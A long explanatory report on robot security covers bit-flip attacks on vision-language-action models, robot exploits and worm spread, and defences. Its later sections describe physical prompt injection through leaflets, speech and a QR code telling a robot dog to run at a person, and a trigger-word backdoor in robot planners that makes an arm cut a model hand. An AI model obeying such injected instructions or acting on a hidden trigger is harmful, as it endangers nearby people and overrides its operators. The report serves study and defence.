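The most fragile parts of the planner were those just before the steps that rescale its internal values. Large language models produce a few values that are much bigger than the rest, and they repeatedly rescale their values using statistics such as the average. One large error can distort those statistics and so change many other values. In one example, an error moved the average from 5.36 to 9.93. The controller's values were more even, so its parts differed little in fragility.

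Timing mattered more for the controller. Errors while the agent was looking for trees mostly made it wander, but errors while it was chopping one down could ruin the task.

Xie and colleagues combined three protections:

- A circuit sets any result outside the normal range to zero.
- A mathematical rotation of the planner's weights, done in advance, spreads the unusually large values across many numbers without changing the correct output.
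- A small network predicts how strongly the controller will prefer one action. A strong preference suggests a critical moment, so the chip raises the controller's voltage.

At 0.75 volts, the unprotected agent almost always failed. The range check restored an average of 71% of the error-free success rate, and adding the rotation raised this to 97%. With all three protections and the lowest voltage that preserved success, computing used 40.6% less energy. The saving for the whole chip was smaller, 29.5% to 37.3%, because memory also uses energy.

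The estimated 15% to 30% gain in battery life assumes that computing uses about as much energy as the motors, or more. If the chip used only a quarter of the robot's energy, cutting the chip's consumption by a third would extend battery life by about 9%.

The researchers also found energy savings with four other robot models, including OpenVLA, but all the tests were simulations and the chip was only a design. A high success rate at low voltage isn't enough to show that the errors are safe, because a Minecraft agent that misses a tree can swing again, but a real robot arm that makes an error may hit someone before it can correct itself.

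### Deliberate bit flips

An attacker can do more damage by choosing which bits to flip than by flipping them at random. In *Bit-Flip Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) calculated which bits in a model's 8-bit weights would change the robot's actions most, then flipped those bits in software. Three flips cut OpenVLA's success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks from 88% to zero, while 300 random flips had little effect.

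How easily a model failed depended on how it produced its actions. OpenVLA chooses each number in an action from 256 possible values. OpenVLA-OFT computes the numbers directly, and a single well-chosen bit flip was enough to make it fail. π0 and π0.5 needed far more flips. They use flow matching, which starts with random noise and refines it into a chunk of actions over several steps.

| Model and LIBERO tasks | Success without flips | Success with chosen flips | Success with random flips |
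|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, Spatial | 88% | 0% (3 flips) | 80% (300 flips) |
| OpenVLA, Long | 50% | 0% (1 flip) | Not tested |
| π0, Object | 87% | 3% (100 flips) | 70% (100 flips) |
| π0.5, Spatial | 93% | 0% (300 flips) | 97% (300 flips) |

One possible explanation is that refinement shrinks disturbances. When the researchers altered the starting noise, the final actions changed less than the noise did. But this doesn't explain the difference between the two flow models. A single flip disturbed π0.5's immediate actions more than π0's, yet π0.5 needed more flips to fail.

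In OpenVLA, the three bit flips changed each action only modestly, but the errors built up over about 200 steps. In a test on recorded images, not on a robot carrying out a task, a different set of three flips reversed the gripper command in 99% of steps and left the arm's motion almost unchanged. A robot with this fault would tend to open its hand when it should close it. The researchers also tried to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a chosen trigger sets off, but the model then failed even without the trigger. *FlipVLA* (2026) later studied backdoors made only with bit flips.

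The team also tested a real six-jointed arm running π0.5. The arm put a block in a bowl in 14 of 20 attempts with normal weights, in 16 of 20 with 100 random changes to the weights, and in none with 100 chosen changes. The random changes were spread over all bit positions and the whole model, whereas 96 of the chosen changes hit sign bits and 99 were in the model's output layer. Changing random sign bits in that layer would have been a fairer comparison.

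An attacker would need a lot of access. The study assumes that the attacker knows the model's design and exact weights, has a few sample observations, and can run a program on a computer that shares memory with the model. The memory must also lack effective error correction. The program could then use Rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing nearby memory.

Gao, Chen and colleagues did not carry out this last step. They cite earlier work that produced eight flips in a graphics chip's memory, so one to five flips may be feasible, but only if the right bits are vulnerable. They don't claim that anyone could produce the hundreds of flips required to attack the flow models. An attacker with full control of the computer could just send false commands, so this attack mainly matters when malicious software has only limited access.

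### Defences and their cost

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra check bits with the data. A common version uses 8 check bits for every 64 data bits, which can correct one flip in each group and detect two. A model with 7 billion 8-bit weights would need about 0.9 gigabytes of extra memory. ECC works well against stray flips, but three or more in the same group can go undetected. *BARE-AI* (2026) warns that ECC fails against deliberate flips and also uses more power, time and chip area. Some small computers can't use ECC. The memory chip on the board in the proton test, for example, did not support it.

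Protecting only the most sensitive weights takes less memory. Gao, Chen and colleagues assumed perfect protection for one early layer of OpenVLA, 3.1% of the weights, and let the attacker choose new targets elsewhere. The model still succeeded in 60% of attempts after 100 bit flips, compared with 90% before the attack. At the ECC rate above, this layer's check bits would take up less than 30 megabytes. For π0, protecting 14% of the part that generates actions did not stop the attack.

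Check codes can also go inside the weights. *SANAI* (2026) tested two designs. One detected every single-bit flip. The other missed most small changes, which hardly affect accuracy, but caught large ones except sign-bit flips. Those always change an 8-bit weight by 128, which its code can't distinguish from no change. This gap is serious because 96 of the 100 changes in the real-arm attack hit sign bits.

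ECC protects stored data but can't detect a mistake in a calculation. The range check in *CREATE* catches some of these mistakes and adds only about 0.1% to the chip's power use, but it misses wrong values that fall within the expected range.

A more thorough check is to run each calculation twice and compare the results, or run it three times and take the majority result. If computing takes half of a robot's power, doubling the computation increases total consumption by 50%, so a battery that lasted three hours would last two. Both calculations could still use the same corrupted weight and produce the same wrong answer, in which case comparing them would not reveal the error.

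Checksums, which compare sums of a calculation's results with independently computed totals, need less extra work, but a failed check usually means repeating the calculation. In the simulations by Xie and colleagues, these repeats became too frequent below 0.85 volts.

The usual defence against crashes is a watchdog timer, a small circuit that the main program must reset at regular intervals. If the program freezes, the timer runs out and restarts the computer or triggers a stop. The timer uses almost no power. It would not have detected the 39 "bird" answers, because the program was still running on schedule.

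Memon and colleagues recommend checking the results as well. A robot could regularly run its VLA on a stored image and instruction and compare the output with the known correct one. A flow model would also need the same starting noise each time. If the VLA normally runs twice a second, one test a minute adds less than 1% to its computing. The test would catch a stuck output, but it could miss a bad weight that affects only other scenes. An error could also last up to a minute before the next test.

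If the test fails, the robot should stop and reload the model from a protected copy. Restarting only the program may leave the error in place, and four of the seven interruptions in the proton test required a reboot or a board reset. The arm receives no new targets while the computer restarts, so its motor controllers and brakes need limits enforced outside the main computer. Without those limits, the arm could drop its load or keep moving.

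## How malware enters robots and spreads between them

Restarting a robot from its stored software usually clears a bit flip, but it may not remove malware (software written to do harm), because an intruder who controls the computer can change the stored software too. The infection then returns with every restart. Malware can steal camera images, disable the robot until its owner pays, or send the motors commands that the learned policy never produced.

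### Ways in

A new robot often has no keyboard or screen, so its owner sets it up from a phone. The phone sends the robot the home Wi-Fi name and password over Bluetooth. The robot has to accept them from a phone it has never connected to, which makes the setup channel an easy target. If the robot doesn't check who is sending, a neighbour within Bluetooth range can set it up instead of the owner. An attacker can also put a command in the password field, and the robot's computer may run it if the setup software doesn't check the input.

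Malware can also enter through the message network inside the robot. ROS 2, the current version of ROS, can make each program prove its identity before it sends messages, but only if an engineer turns this feature on. Without it, any device that joins the network can publish commands. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27509* describes a flaw of this kind in the Go2, a four-legged "robot dog" from the Chinese maker Unitree. (CVE numbers identify publicly disclosed flaws in an international catalogue.) Someone on the Go2's network could plant a program that stayed in place after a restart and ran with full control of the computer when the operator pressed a button on the remote control. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports a similar gap in the Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use.

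Many robots also keep a connection open to their maker's cloud so that the owner's phone can reach them from anywhere. A home router normally blocks unsolicited incoming connections, but it lets commands from the cloud through because the robot opened the connection. The owner therefore depends on the maker's servers to check who is allowed to command which robot.

Updates are a fourth way for malware to enter a robot, because whoever can replace a robot's firmware controls the robot. The usual protection is a digital signature, which only someone with the maker's secret key can produce. Some robots have only a checksum, a short number that the robot computes from the file and compares with the expected value. A checksum detects a bit flipped during download, but an attacker can compute a matching one for a false update. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity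 AI*, found this weakness in the Hypershell X, a motorised frame that helps its wearer walk. They also found that a window-cleaning robot, the HOBOT S7 Pro, accepted firmware data over Bluetooth without checking for a signature, though they tested this only with harmless data.

### What an intruder can control

Each of these routes can lead to root access, which is full control of a computer's operating system. On the kitchen arm, an intruder with root access could watch through both cameras, stop the VLA and publish joint targets on the channel that the motor controllers read. A less obvious attack would leave the VLA running and shift each of its targets by 2 centimetres, or alter its weights.

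Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, quotes a similar list from Olivier Laflamme, a security researcher who took over a Unitree G1 humanoid. The list includes spying through the cameras and microphones, replacing the robot's AI models, changing how it moves and turning off collision detection. Laflamme says the G1 weighs about 90 pounds (41 kilograms), enough to seriously harm a child.

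Separate motor controllers may limit the damage. A joint's controller often has its own small processor, which can enforce limits on torque, speed and angle whatever the main computer sends. Suppose the kitchen arm's shoulder controller allows no more than 30 newton-metres and 1 radian per second. The hand, 70 centimetres away, could then push with at most about 43 newtons (roughly the weight of 4.4 kilograms) and move no faster than 0.7 metres per second. Within those limits, an intruder could still tip boiling water over someone.

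The limits also hold only if the main computer can't change them. Engineers often tune a motor controller by sending it new settings from the main computer, and an intruder with root access may be able to do the same. Even limits that can't be changed wouldn't stop malware from making a humanoid fall. A two-legged robot stays upright because a computer keeps coordinating its leg joints, and malware on that computer can stop the program that does this.

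### UniPwn

In September 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published UniPwn, a way to get root access from Bluetooth range to Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) describes it as the first major public attack method for a commercial humanoid that the magazine knew of.

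UniPwn combined two weaknesses in the Wi-Fi setup. The robots encrypted their setup messages, but all with the same keys, which Makris had already published in July. They also passed the Wi-Fi name and password to a program with root access without checking either for commands. A stranger would have found it much harder to reach the unchecked input if each robot had had its own key. Input checks alone would have stopped a stranger from running programs on the robots, but not from changing their Wi-Fi settings.

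The flaw affected both robot dogs and humanoids because they share much of their software. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), traces the firmware of all Unitree models to one codebase, MIT Cheetah. Sharing code saves a maker a lot of work, but a single mistake can then affect all its models.

Makris told IEEE Spectrum that the published demonstration only rebooted a robot. Makris warned that an attacker could instead hide a program in the startup routine to steal data and block new firmware without the owner's knowledge. Because the attack worked over Bluetooth, infected robots could also infect others nearby. Makris was especially worried about police in Nottinghamshire, England, who had begun testing a Go2 and had not responded to the researchers' attempts to warn them.

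The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025, but the company stopped replying in July. On 29 September, nine days after they published, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would release them soon. *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) shows Benn Jordan running commands on a Unitree robot dog through its Wi-Fi password, about seven and a half months after that announcement. The dog may have been running old firmware, in which case the fix had not reached every robot.

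### UniBLEed

Laflamme spent about three months on the G1 and published the results, called UniBLEed, on 27 August 2026. The results cover the G1 EDU, which Unitree lists separately from the ordinary G1. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes two independent ways to get root access to the computer that controls the robot's movement.

The first attack went through the robot's chatbot service, which didn't properly check uploaded files. Anyone who could reach the robot's network could use the service to run a program with root access. The attacker didn't have to mislead the language model, because the fault was in ordinary file handling.

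The second attack started from Bluetooth range. Unlike the robots in UniPwn, each G1 had its own secret key, but Unitree's cloud would give it to anyone with a Unitree account, without checking that they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup functions, where a memory error could give them root access. Laflamme also used the chatbot flaw to get information that made the Bluetooth attack work. *CVE-2026-76640* (2026), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, also lists unsafe handling of text in the Wi-Fi setup script. Eleven months after UniPwn, the same part of Unitree's software still had a similar kind of flaw.

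Unitree responded much better this time. It added the ownership check to its cloud in July 2026, before Laflamme published, and paid a $5,000 reward for the two reports, according to Paganini. The check stopped the attack in the form Laflamme demonstrated. An attacker would now need an account that the cloud links to the target robot, or a copy of the key obtained before the check was added.

It is less clear whether Unitree has fixed the firmware. In late August, The Hacker News could not find a version that Unitree had confirmed as fixed. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that, according to Laflamme, version 1.5.5.0, released on 1 September, blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it. Even if a test showed that the attack no longer works, some of the flaws might remain, because fixing one is enough to block an attack that relies on several.

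Laflamme also showed, in a test with two G1s in one room, that one could take over the other without further help from a person. An outbreak also depends on how many vulnerable robots an infected one meets and how long it stays infected.

### One server, many robots

An attacker can gain access to many robots through the cloud without malware spreading between them. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a talk in a programme of the German hacker association Chaos Computer Club, Shipei Qu, Zikai Xu and Xuangan Xiao described a flaw in Unitree's cloud management that let them take over any G1 robot connected to the internet.

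Each Shark robot vacuum held a digital certificate, a file that proved its identity to the cloud. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., a researcher known as tokay0 found that the certificates carried far too many permissions, so someone who extracted one vacuum's certificate could send commands to others in the same cloud region. The researcher bought two vacuums and used one's certificate to control the other. Küstür (2026), in *Shark robot süpürge açığı evleri riske atıyor*, lists live camera images, maps of the home and saved Wi-Fi passwords among the exposed data.

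In 24 hours, the researcher tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one region. About 674,000 of those vacuums sent the kind of reply associated with the command feature and might have been open to attack, though tokay0 took over only one. Shark's maker fixed the problem on its own servers in July 2026, so owners didn't have to install anything. A server fix can protect hundreds of thousands of machines in a day, whereas a firmware fix has to be installed on each one.

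TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) retells an investigation by The Verge into a talking toy robot. Security researcher Sammy Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be all 68,000 active robots. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

Azdoufal could also change what the robots said. A reporter for The Verge bought one, and Azdoufal altered its memory and the way its language model responded. The robot then called the reporter by the wrong name, falsely said that both the reporter's parents had died in a car crash, and argued that the Earth is flat. In a later test, it gave sexually explicit commands. Some safeguards still worked, since the robot warned the reporter against getting into a stranger's car.

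Azdoufal said that an attacker could change the whole fleet at once, but he tried the change on only one robot. The attack apparently required no malware on the toy. If the altered memory was on the company's servers, reinstalling the robot's firmware would not have removed it. The toy could do little physical damage, but a robot arm whose planner runs in the cloud could receive altered instructions in the same way.

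### When a worm keeps spreading

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone's help. Whether it keeps spreading depends on R, the average number of new robots that each infected robot infects. A simple estimate is

R = c × s × p × T

where c is the number of different robots that an infected one meets each day, s the share of them that are vulnerable, p the chance that an attack on a vulnerable robot works, and T the number of days before someone cleans the infected robot.

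In a hypothetical fleet of delivery robots, each robot meets two others a day on the street, 60% of robots are vulnerable, half of the attacks on vulnerable robots work, and an infected robot goes five days before a technician cleans it. Each infected robot then infects an average of R = 2 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 5 = 3 others. Those three infect nine more, and after four rounds the worm has reached about 121 robots, including the first.

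If R is below 1, each round of infections is smaller than the last and the outbreak dies out. The average number of robots infected, counting the first, is 1/(1 − R). The table shows the effect of changing one thing at a time in the same fleet.

| Change | R | Average number of robots infected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | Grows until few vulnerable robots are left |
| Updates cut the vulnerable share to 15% | 0.75 | 4 |
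| Operators turn off Bluetooth on most robots, so each meets one reachable robot every two days | 0.75 | 4 |
| Technicians clean infected robots within a day | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| The malware blocks updates and stays for ten days | 6 | Grows until few vulnerable robots are left |

An operator can therefore stop the worm without updating every robot. In this fleet, the outbreak dies out once fewer than 20% of robots are vulnerable. TechRadar's *Calm down everyone* makes the same point about UniPwn in general terms, saying that its spread would depend on the robots' settings, updates and operators' habits. Shared firmware makes a worm harder to stop because it raises the share of robots that are vulnerable.

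The formula assumes that robots keep meeting new robots, but many don't. Suppose a warehouse has 20 vulnerable robots within Bluetooth range of each other. The first infected robot might infect the other 19 in an afternoon, but then the worm has no robots left within range to infect. Bluetooth usually reaches tens of metres, so the worm can get to another warehouse only if an infected robot travels there or the worm uses the internet.

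Counting infected buildings can be more useful than counting infected robots. If each infected warehouse infects an average of 0.2 others, an outbreak that starts in one warehouse will reach about 1.25 warehouses in total, even though it infects every robot in them. A repair workshop that receives robots from many customers, a rental company or a trade fair could raise both numbers considerably. Inside a building, someone has to isolate the whole group before removing the worm from each robot, because a clean but still vulnerable robot can catch it again from its neighbour.

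Laflamme's test shows only that p is greater than zero for at least one pair of G1s. With two robots, R can't exceed 1 however effective the attack is.

### From the 2017 survey to robot ransomware

Researchers had found many of the same weaknesses years earlier. IOActive (2017) announced "rampant" vulnerabilities in home, business and industrial robots. The company, which sells security testing for robots, examined more than a dozen robots from makers including SoftBank, Universal Robots and UBTECH and found nearly 50 flaws, such as network services with no login, unencrypted communications and unsigned updates.

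IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) looks back at how robot makers responded. Four of six replied to the company's reports in 2017. Two promised fixes but never delivered them, and one flaw took more than a year to fix.

IOActive followed the survey in 2018 with what it calls the first ransomware attack on robots. Ransomware makes a machine or its data unusable until the owner pays. The researchers infected two SoftBank humanoids that talk to people, NAO and Pepper, with a demonstration version. It disrupted the robots' work and disabled the factory reset, which normally lets an owner restore the original software. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite Akerbeltz, which some of them created in 2020 to demonstrate ransomware on industrial arms from Universal Robots.

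Ransomware on an office computer usually encrypts files, so a good backup defeats it. A robot may store few valuable files, but disabling it can hold up a production line. If the factory reset no longer works, the owner may have to send the robot back to the maker, and each day of waiting adds to the pressure to pay. Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* advises companies to plan how they would keep operating if their whole fleet had to go offline. Recorded Future sells information about security threats, but such a plan would be just as useful after a mechanical recall.

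### An AI tool tests three consumer robots

AI tools have made robot flaws easier to find. In the March 2026 study by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, an AI tool called CAI examined a Hookii lawnmower, the Hypershell exoskeleton and the HOBOT window cleaner. The researchers gave CAI only each product's name. It looked for ways to connect to each robot, searched for weaknesses and tried to exploit them. People guided the work and stepped in when a test reached a manufacturer's servers.

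The study lists 38 flaws.

| Robot | Flaws | Most serious effects |
|---|---|---|
| Hookii lawnmower | 9 | Root access without a login, and control of other mowers through the cloud |
| Hypershell exoskeleton | 12 | Motor commands over Bluetooth without a login |
| HOBOT window cleaner | 17 | Movement commands and firmware changes over Bluetooth without a login |

The lawnmower had the widest exposure. Anyone on the local network could get root access through a debugging service. Every mower also stored the same username and password for Hookii's message server, and the server's administrator account still had its default password. The researchers used that account to list 267 connected mowers and confirmed that they could send commands to any of them.

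The mower also had its own mobile-phone connection, which its owner couldn't turn off through any documented setting. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches had advised Unitree owners in 2025 to put their robots on an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. Those steps would not have closed the mower's separate connection to the cloud.

The other two robots could hurt people more directly. The exoskeleton's Bluetooth link offered 177 commands, some of which controlled the motors on the wearer's legs. The researchers suspected that an arithmetic error could reverse a motor setting, but they didn't confirm it. The window-cleaning robot holds on to the glass by suction, and someone within about 70 metres might be able to switch the suction off and make the robot fall.

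Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues conclude that AI has removed the need for expert knowledge, but robot-security specialists guided CAI in their study, so the study doesn't show what a beginner could do with it. Their evidence for faster work is also weaker than their evidence for the flaws. They estimate that CAI needed about 7 hours for all three robots and that experts would have needed about 33, but they describe these times as approximate, not as controlled measurements. An outside human team got similar results on the exoskeleton in about 5 hours, far less than the "months of specialized security research" in the study's summary.

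The count of 38 flaws also calls for caution, because the researchers rated the severity themselves, never tested two of the exoskeleton's flaws on a working device, and saw one of the cloud flaws only once. But even if a third of the flaws turned out to be minor, open motor commands and a server that still had its default password would be serious.

The researchers also have a commercial interest. Most work for Alias Robotics, which makes CAI and sells a security product for robots, and the study argues that robots need AI-based defences. One works for IOActive, and Laflamme took part as an outside collaborator. RAND, a research institute outside the security trade, is more moderate. It warns that millions of robots could be one software update away from serving hostile AI systems, but judges that existing good practice could reduce the risks if companies applied it properly.

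### How many known flaws have a fix

The Robotic Hacking Community, a group with ties to the DEF CON hacker conference, launched an open database of robot flaws on 2 December 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives figures from the group's first analysis, which covers flaws in robots, drones and their AI software up to 16 November.

| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| All records: an attacker can use the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
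| Robot records: an attacker can use the flaw over a network, with no login or action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot records: the group confirmed that a fix exists | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot records: the flaw could seriously affect physical safety | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

For AI software, 90% of records had a confirmed fix. The gap between AI software and robots is plausible, since a company can quickly update a program on its own servers, while a robot may need new firmware, tests on real hardware and an owner who installs the update. But a flaw without a confirmed fix isn't necessarily still open, because the maker may have fixed it without announcing the change.

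These are shares of published flaws, so an owner can't use them to estimate how likely a particular robot is to have one. Researchers study the robots they can afford, and Mayoral-Vilches told IEEE Spectrum that Unitree's robots attract so much attention because they are cheap and easy to buy. A more expensive robot with no published flaws may be safer, or researchers may not have tested it. Only eight of the 1,134 records describe flaws that an attacker must touch the hardware to exploit, which may also partly reflect what researchers choose to test.

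Some flaws never get a CVE number, which makes them harder to count. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request CVE numbers for the 38 flaws they found, because they consider the system ineffective at getting products fixed. They tried to contact all three makers, and Hypershell replied that it was not accepting vulnerability reports or outside security research.

The database also has a commercial connection, since the security firm VicOne helped build it, according to Modern Robotics & A.I. The estimate of physical danger deserves the most caution because it is the Robotic Hacking Community's own judgement, not a count of actual attacks.

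### Attacks outside the laboratory

The robot worms and ransomware described above are demonstrations by researchers. GCVE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025) lists UniPwn's exploitation status as proof of concept and the flaw as not automatable, although its discoverers consider it suitable for a worm. Both may be right, because an infected robot could attack its neighbours automatically while the first attacker still had to be within Bluetooth range. According to CraftedSignal's *Unitree G1 EDU Firmware BLE Authentication Bypass and RCE* (2026), the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have used did not include the UniBLEed Bluetooth flaw in August 2026. Modern Robotics & A.I. found no public evidence that criminals had exploited the Shark flaw.

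In 2024, Australia's ABC News reported that intruders had taken control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in homes in several US cities and shouted abuse through the speakers. The intruders controlled individual machines remotely, which is a much simpler attack than malware that copies itself from one robot to the next.

An infection could also go unnoticed. Few owners can inspect a robot's software, and malware that only copies camera images may not change how the robot moves. A lack of reported infections is therefore weaker evidence that robots are free of malware than it is for office computers, which often run programs that look for it.

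The lawnmower study found one possible sign of a real intrusion. When the researchers examined Hookii's message server, an outside computer had been connected for 49 days and had downloaded about 725 megabytes of data. The computer could have belonged to an intruder who had guessed the default password, or to a contractor doing legitimate work. The download figures don't show whether it ever sent a command to a mower.

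## How attackers mislead the robot's AI model

A robot that runs on an AI model chooses its movements based on input from its cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Someone can therefore change how the robot moves without breaking into its computer, by putting a leaflet in front of the camera, speaking near the microphone or sticking a tag on an object. A malware scan would find nothing, because the attack doesn't change the robot's software.

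*Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) surveys 58 attack studies and 61 defence studies published up to August 2026. It classifies each attack by the first thing the attacker corrupts, which separates cases that can look alike. If a camera reads a printed sign correctly and the model obeys it, the error is that the model treated the sign as an order. If someone distorts the image itself, the model receives false data. A more reliable camera would help only against the distorted image.

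### Instructions in the robot's surroundings

Prompt injection means placing text or speech where a model will take it for an instruction. It can work on a robot because the model processes the owner's order together with any words in the camera image. The kitchen arm's model has to learn to follow "put the cup on the shelf" when the owner says it but not when it is printed on a box.

*當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (黃, 2026) describes a robot dog demonstration by the security firm VicOne at Taiwan's CYBERSEC 2026 conference. VicOne had trained the dog's VLA model to make it take a fighting stance when shown a picture of a boxer and trace a heart with its front legs when shown a picture of a smiling woman. When a researcher placed a leaflet with large, bold words about fighting in front of the woman's picture, the dog punched.

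The demonstration used a real robot but is weak evidence about other robots. VicOne had trained the model itself, and the leaflet only had to make it switch from one learned gesture to another. The leaflet also covered part of the picture, and 黃 doesn't mention a test with a harmless leaflet, which would have shown whether the words made the difference.

The spoken attack came from a team called BT6 at the Black Hat USA 2026 security conference. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026) reports that BT6 used a Unitree Go2 robot dog with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0 as its planners. The team needed only the dog's standard camera and microphone, and did not have to steal a password or alter the firmware. The planner took certain phrases spoken nearby as part of its situation and could then choose more aggressive behaviour. In another test,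 the dog's behaviour changed noticeably after it read a QR code containing an instruction to run at a person and jump.

BT6 describes three kinds of failure. The robot may move in a way that violates its task or safety rules, the attacker may in effect replace the operator in giving orders, or the robot may ignore, delay or reinterpret the operator's later orders. The third failure would be especially dangerous for a person nearby, because calling "stop" might not work.

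The robot's built-in skills limit what an injected instruction can do. BT6 reports that the Go2's firmware includes a skill for attacking people and a separate command that turns off obstacle avoidance. If Unitree removed both, the same injected instruction would probably do less harm. The file-upload flaw in the G1's chatbot service is a separate problem.

Neither account gives a success rate, but Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026) measured one for printed notes in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*. They put each of 20 notes on a table below three coloured baskets and photographed the scene from above. Some notes looked like ordinary signs, while others changed the sorting rule, were written as if by an authority or contradicted the operator. A planner received the photograph with an order to put fruit in the blue basket, and had to choose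 an object and a basket.

The researchers tried three arrangements of the table and three wordings of the order, and ran each combination ten times. The experiment had 5,670 trials across three models, including trials with a neutral note as a control. The notes produced the attacker's chosen result in 29.4% of trials with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 27.0% with GPT-4o and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B.

The models' written explanations suggest that attack success rates differed partly because some models noticed the notes more often, and partly because some were more likely to obey the notes they noticed. Models often mentioned a note without following it, but rarely followed one without mentioning it. A low success rate can therefore result from overlooking small print rather than from good judgement, and a model with this weakness might become easier to attack if its vision improved.

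No robot moved in these trials, and newer planners may respond differently. But notes that claimed authority or forbade the correct choice misled all three models, so an attacker may not need to know which model a robot uses.

Samarakoon and colleagues also tested three defences, and each reduced the attacks substantially:

- telling the model to ignore any instructions in the scene
- asking the same model, in a separate query, whether the plan follows the original order
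- masking the text in the image before the model receives it

Defences that mask text may impair tasks that require reading. For example, a robot can't sort medicines if all the labels are masked.

### A backdoor in the planner

An attacker can also train a backdoor into a model before the robot goes into service, then activate it later with a trigger. *MuTRAP* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) describes a backdoor that researchers at Binghamton University in New York built for robot planners. They presented it, along with a defence, at the major robotics conference IROS in 2026, according to *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* (DeGeurin, 2026).

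Many robots send their tasks to a large language model on someone else's server. The robot's builder can't retrain that model but can adapt it by training a small set of numbers, called a soft prompt, that accompanies every instruction. The MuTRAP attack hides a backdoor in the soft prompt. The attacker must supply the training data or have access to the training, but doesn't need to change the large model or flip bits in the robot's memory.

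Some of the training examples pair an ordinary instruction with the correct plan, while others add a trigger word to the instruction and pair it with a harmful plan. Training minimises the error on both kinds at once, so the planner works normally until it receives the trigger. A buyer who tests it on everyday tasks sees nothing wrong.

Al Nahian and colleagues tested a backdoor in seven fairly small language models, none with more than about 8 billion weights. When the instruction contained a trigger, the models produced the complete harmful sequence in 97.3% to 100% of cases. Without a trigger, at least 99.4% of plans were free of harmful actions. The researchers also used five of the models to write ordinary plans for six household tasks, then ran the plans in a simulator. Average success was slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, although it rose on some tasks and fell on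 others.

An owner might discover a backdoor if ordinary words set it off by accident. When the researchers planted 20 triggers chosen by older methods, unrelated words could produce a harmful plan in about 40% of tests. Their own method of choosing triggers cut this to 1.6%, and even the least reliable of its 20 triggers worked 98.1% of the time.

These percentages describe written plans. For a physical demonstration, the team used an arm on a wheeled base, with toy fruit, a toy knife and a model hand. The robot's task was to serve an apple. It planned to find the apple, put it on a cutting board and pick up the knife, as expected, but the last step was to cut the hand instead of the apple. The arm then made the cutting motion on the model hand. The paper gives no success rate for the real robot.

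The trigger has to reach the planner as part of an instruction, so who is allowed to give the robot orders matters more than who is physically near it. A trigger helps an attacker avoid detection, because a safety filter might refuse an openly harmful request or an operator might notice it in the log. A strange word at the end of a request for an apple looks more like a typing error. The robot must also have a skill that can carry out the harmful step. If its cutting skill had accepted only food as a target, the plan would have failed.

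Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, considers the attack practical because many robot companies don't train their own language models. He says in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn* (Patel, 2026) that they may use a model trained by a third party with more computing power or more knowledge of kitchens or warehouses. An attack through a third-party model is therefore plausible, but the researchers demonstrated theirs on a model they had compromised themselves.

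### Checking orders and plans in context

A text filter that reads only the order would pass "throw the box away" even if the box contained someone's medicine, because the order is harmless when the box is empty and the filter has no information about what is inside. It would also pass the order to put a cup of boiling water on a shelf above a child.

Liu and colleagues also point out that even a harmless sentence in the robot's surroundings should not override the user's order. For example, a sign that directs visitors to the left shouldn't redirect a robot whose user told it to go right. They propose that every piece of information carry a record of where it came from and what it may change. Only five of the 61 defence studies cover text and signs in the surroundings, while 46 cover the robot's actions.

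The Binghamton team's defence deals with context more than authority. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a plan in which a robot pours bleach into a cup, moves the cup to a table and later uses it to serve coffee. Ordinary steps in between make the connection between the bleach and the coffee hard to notice.

PROTEA first trims the description of the room to the objects the plan involves. A language model then checks the plan one step at a time, using the current state of those objects and the earlier steps to decide whether each action is malicious. If the model finds a malicious action, the robot stops. Otherwise, another query updates the description, for example to record that the cup now contains bleach.

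To test PROTEA, the researchers took 750 household plans from a simulator and inserted harmful behaviour into them. In the hardest cases, at least five harmless steps separated the harmful ones. The table compares PROTEA with a simpler check, in which the same judge reads the whole plan once.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, single check | Harmful plans caught, PROTEA | Alarms that were correct, single check | Alarms that were correct, PROTEA |
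|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 85.6% | 96.3% | 75.4% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 94.6% | 92.9% | 68.9% |

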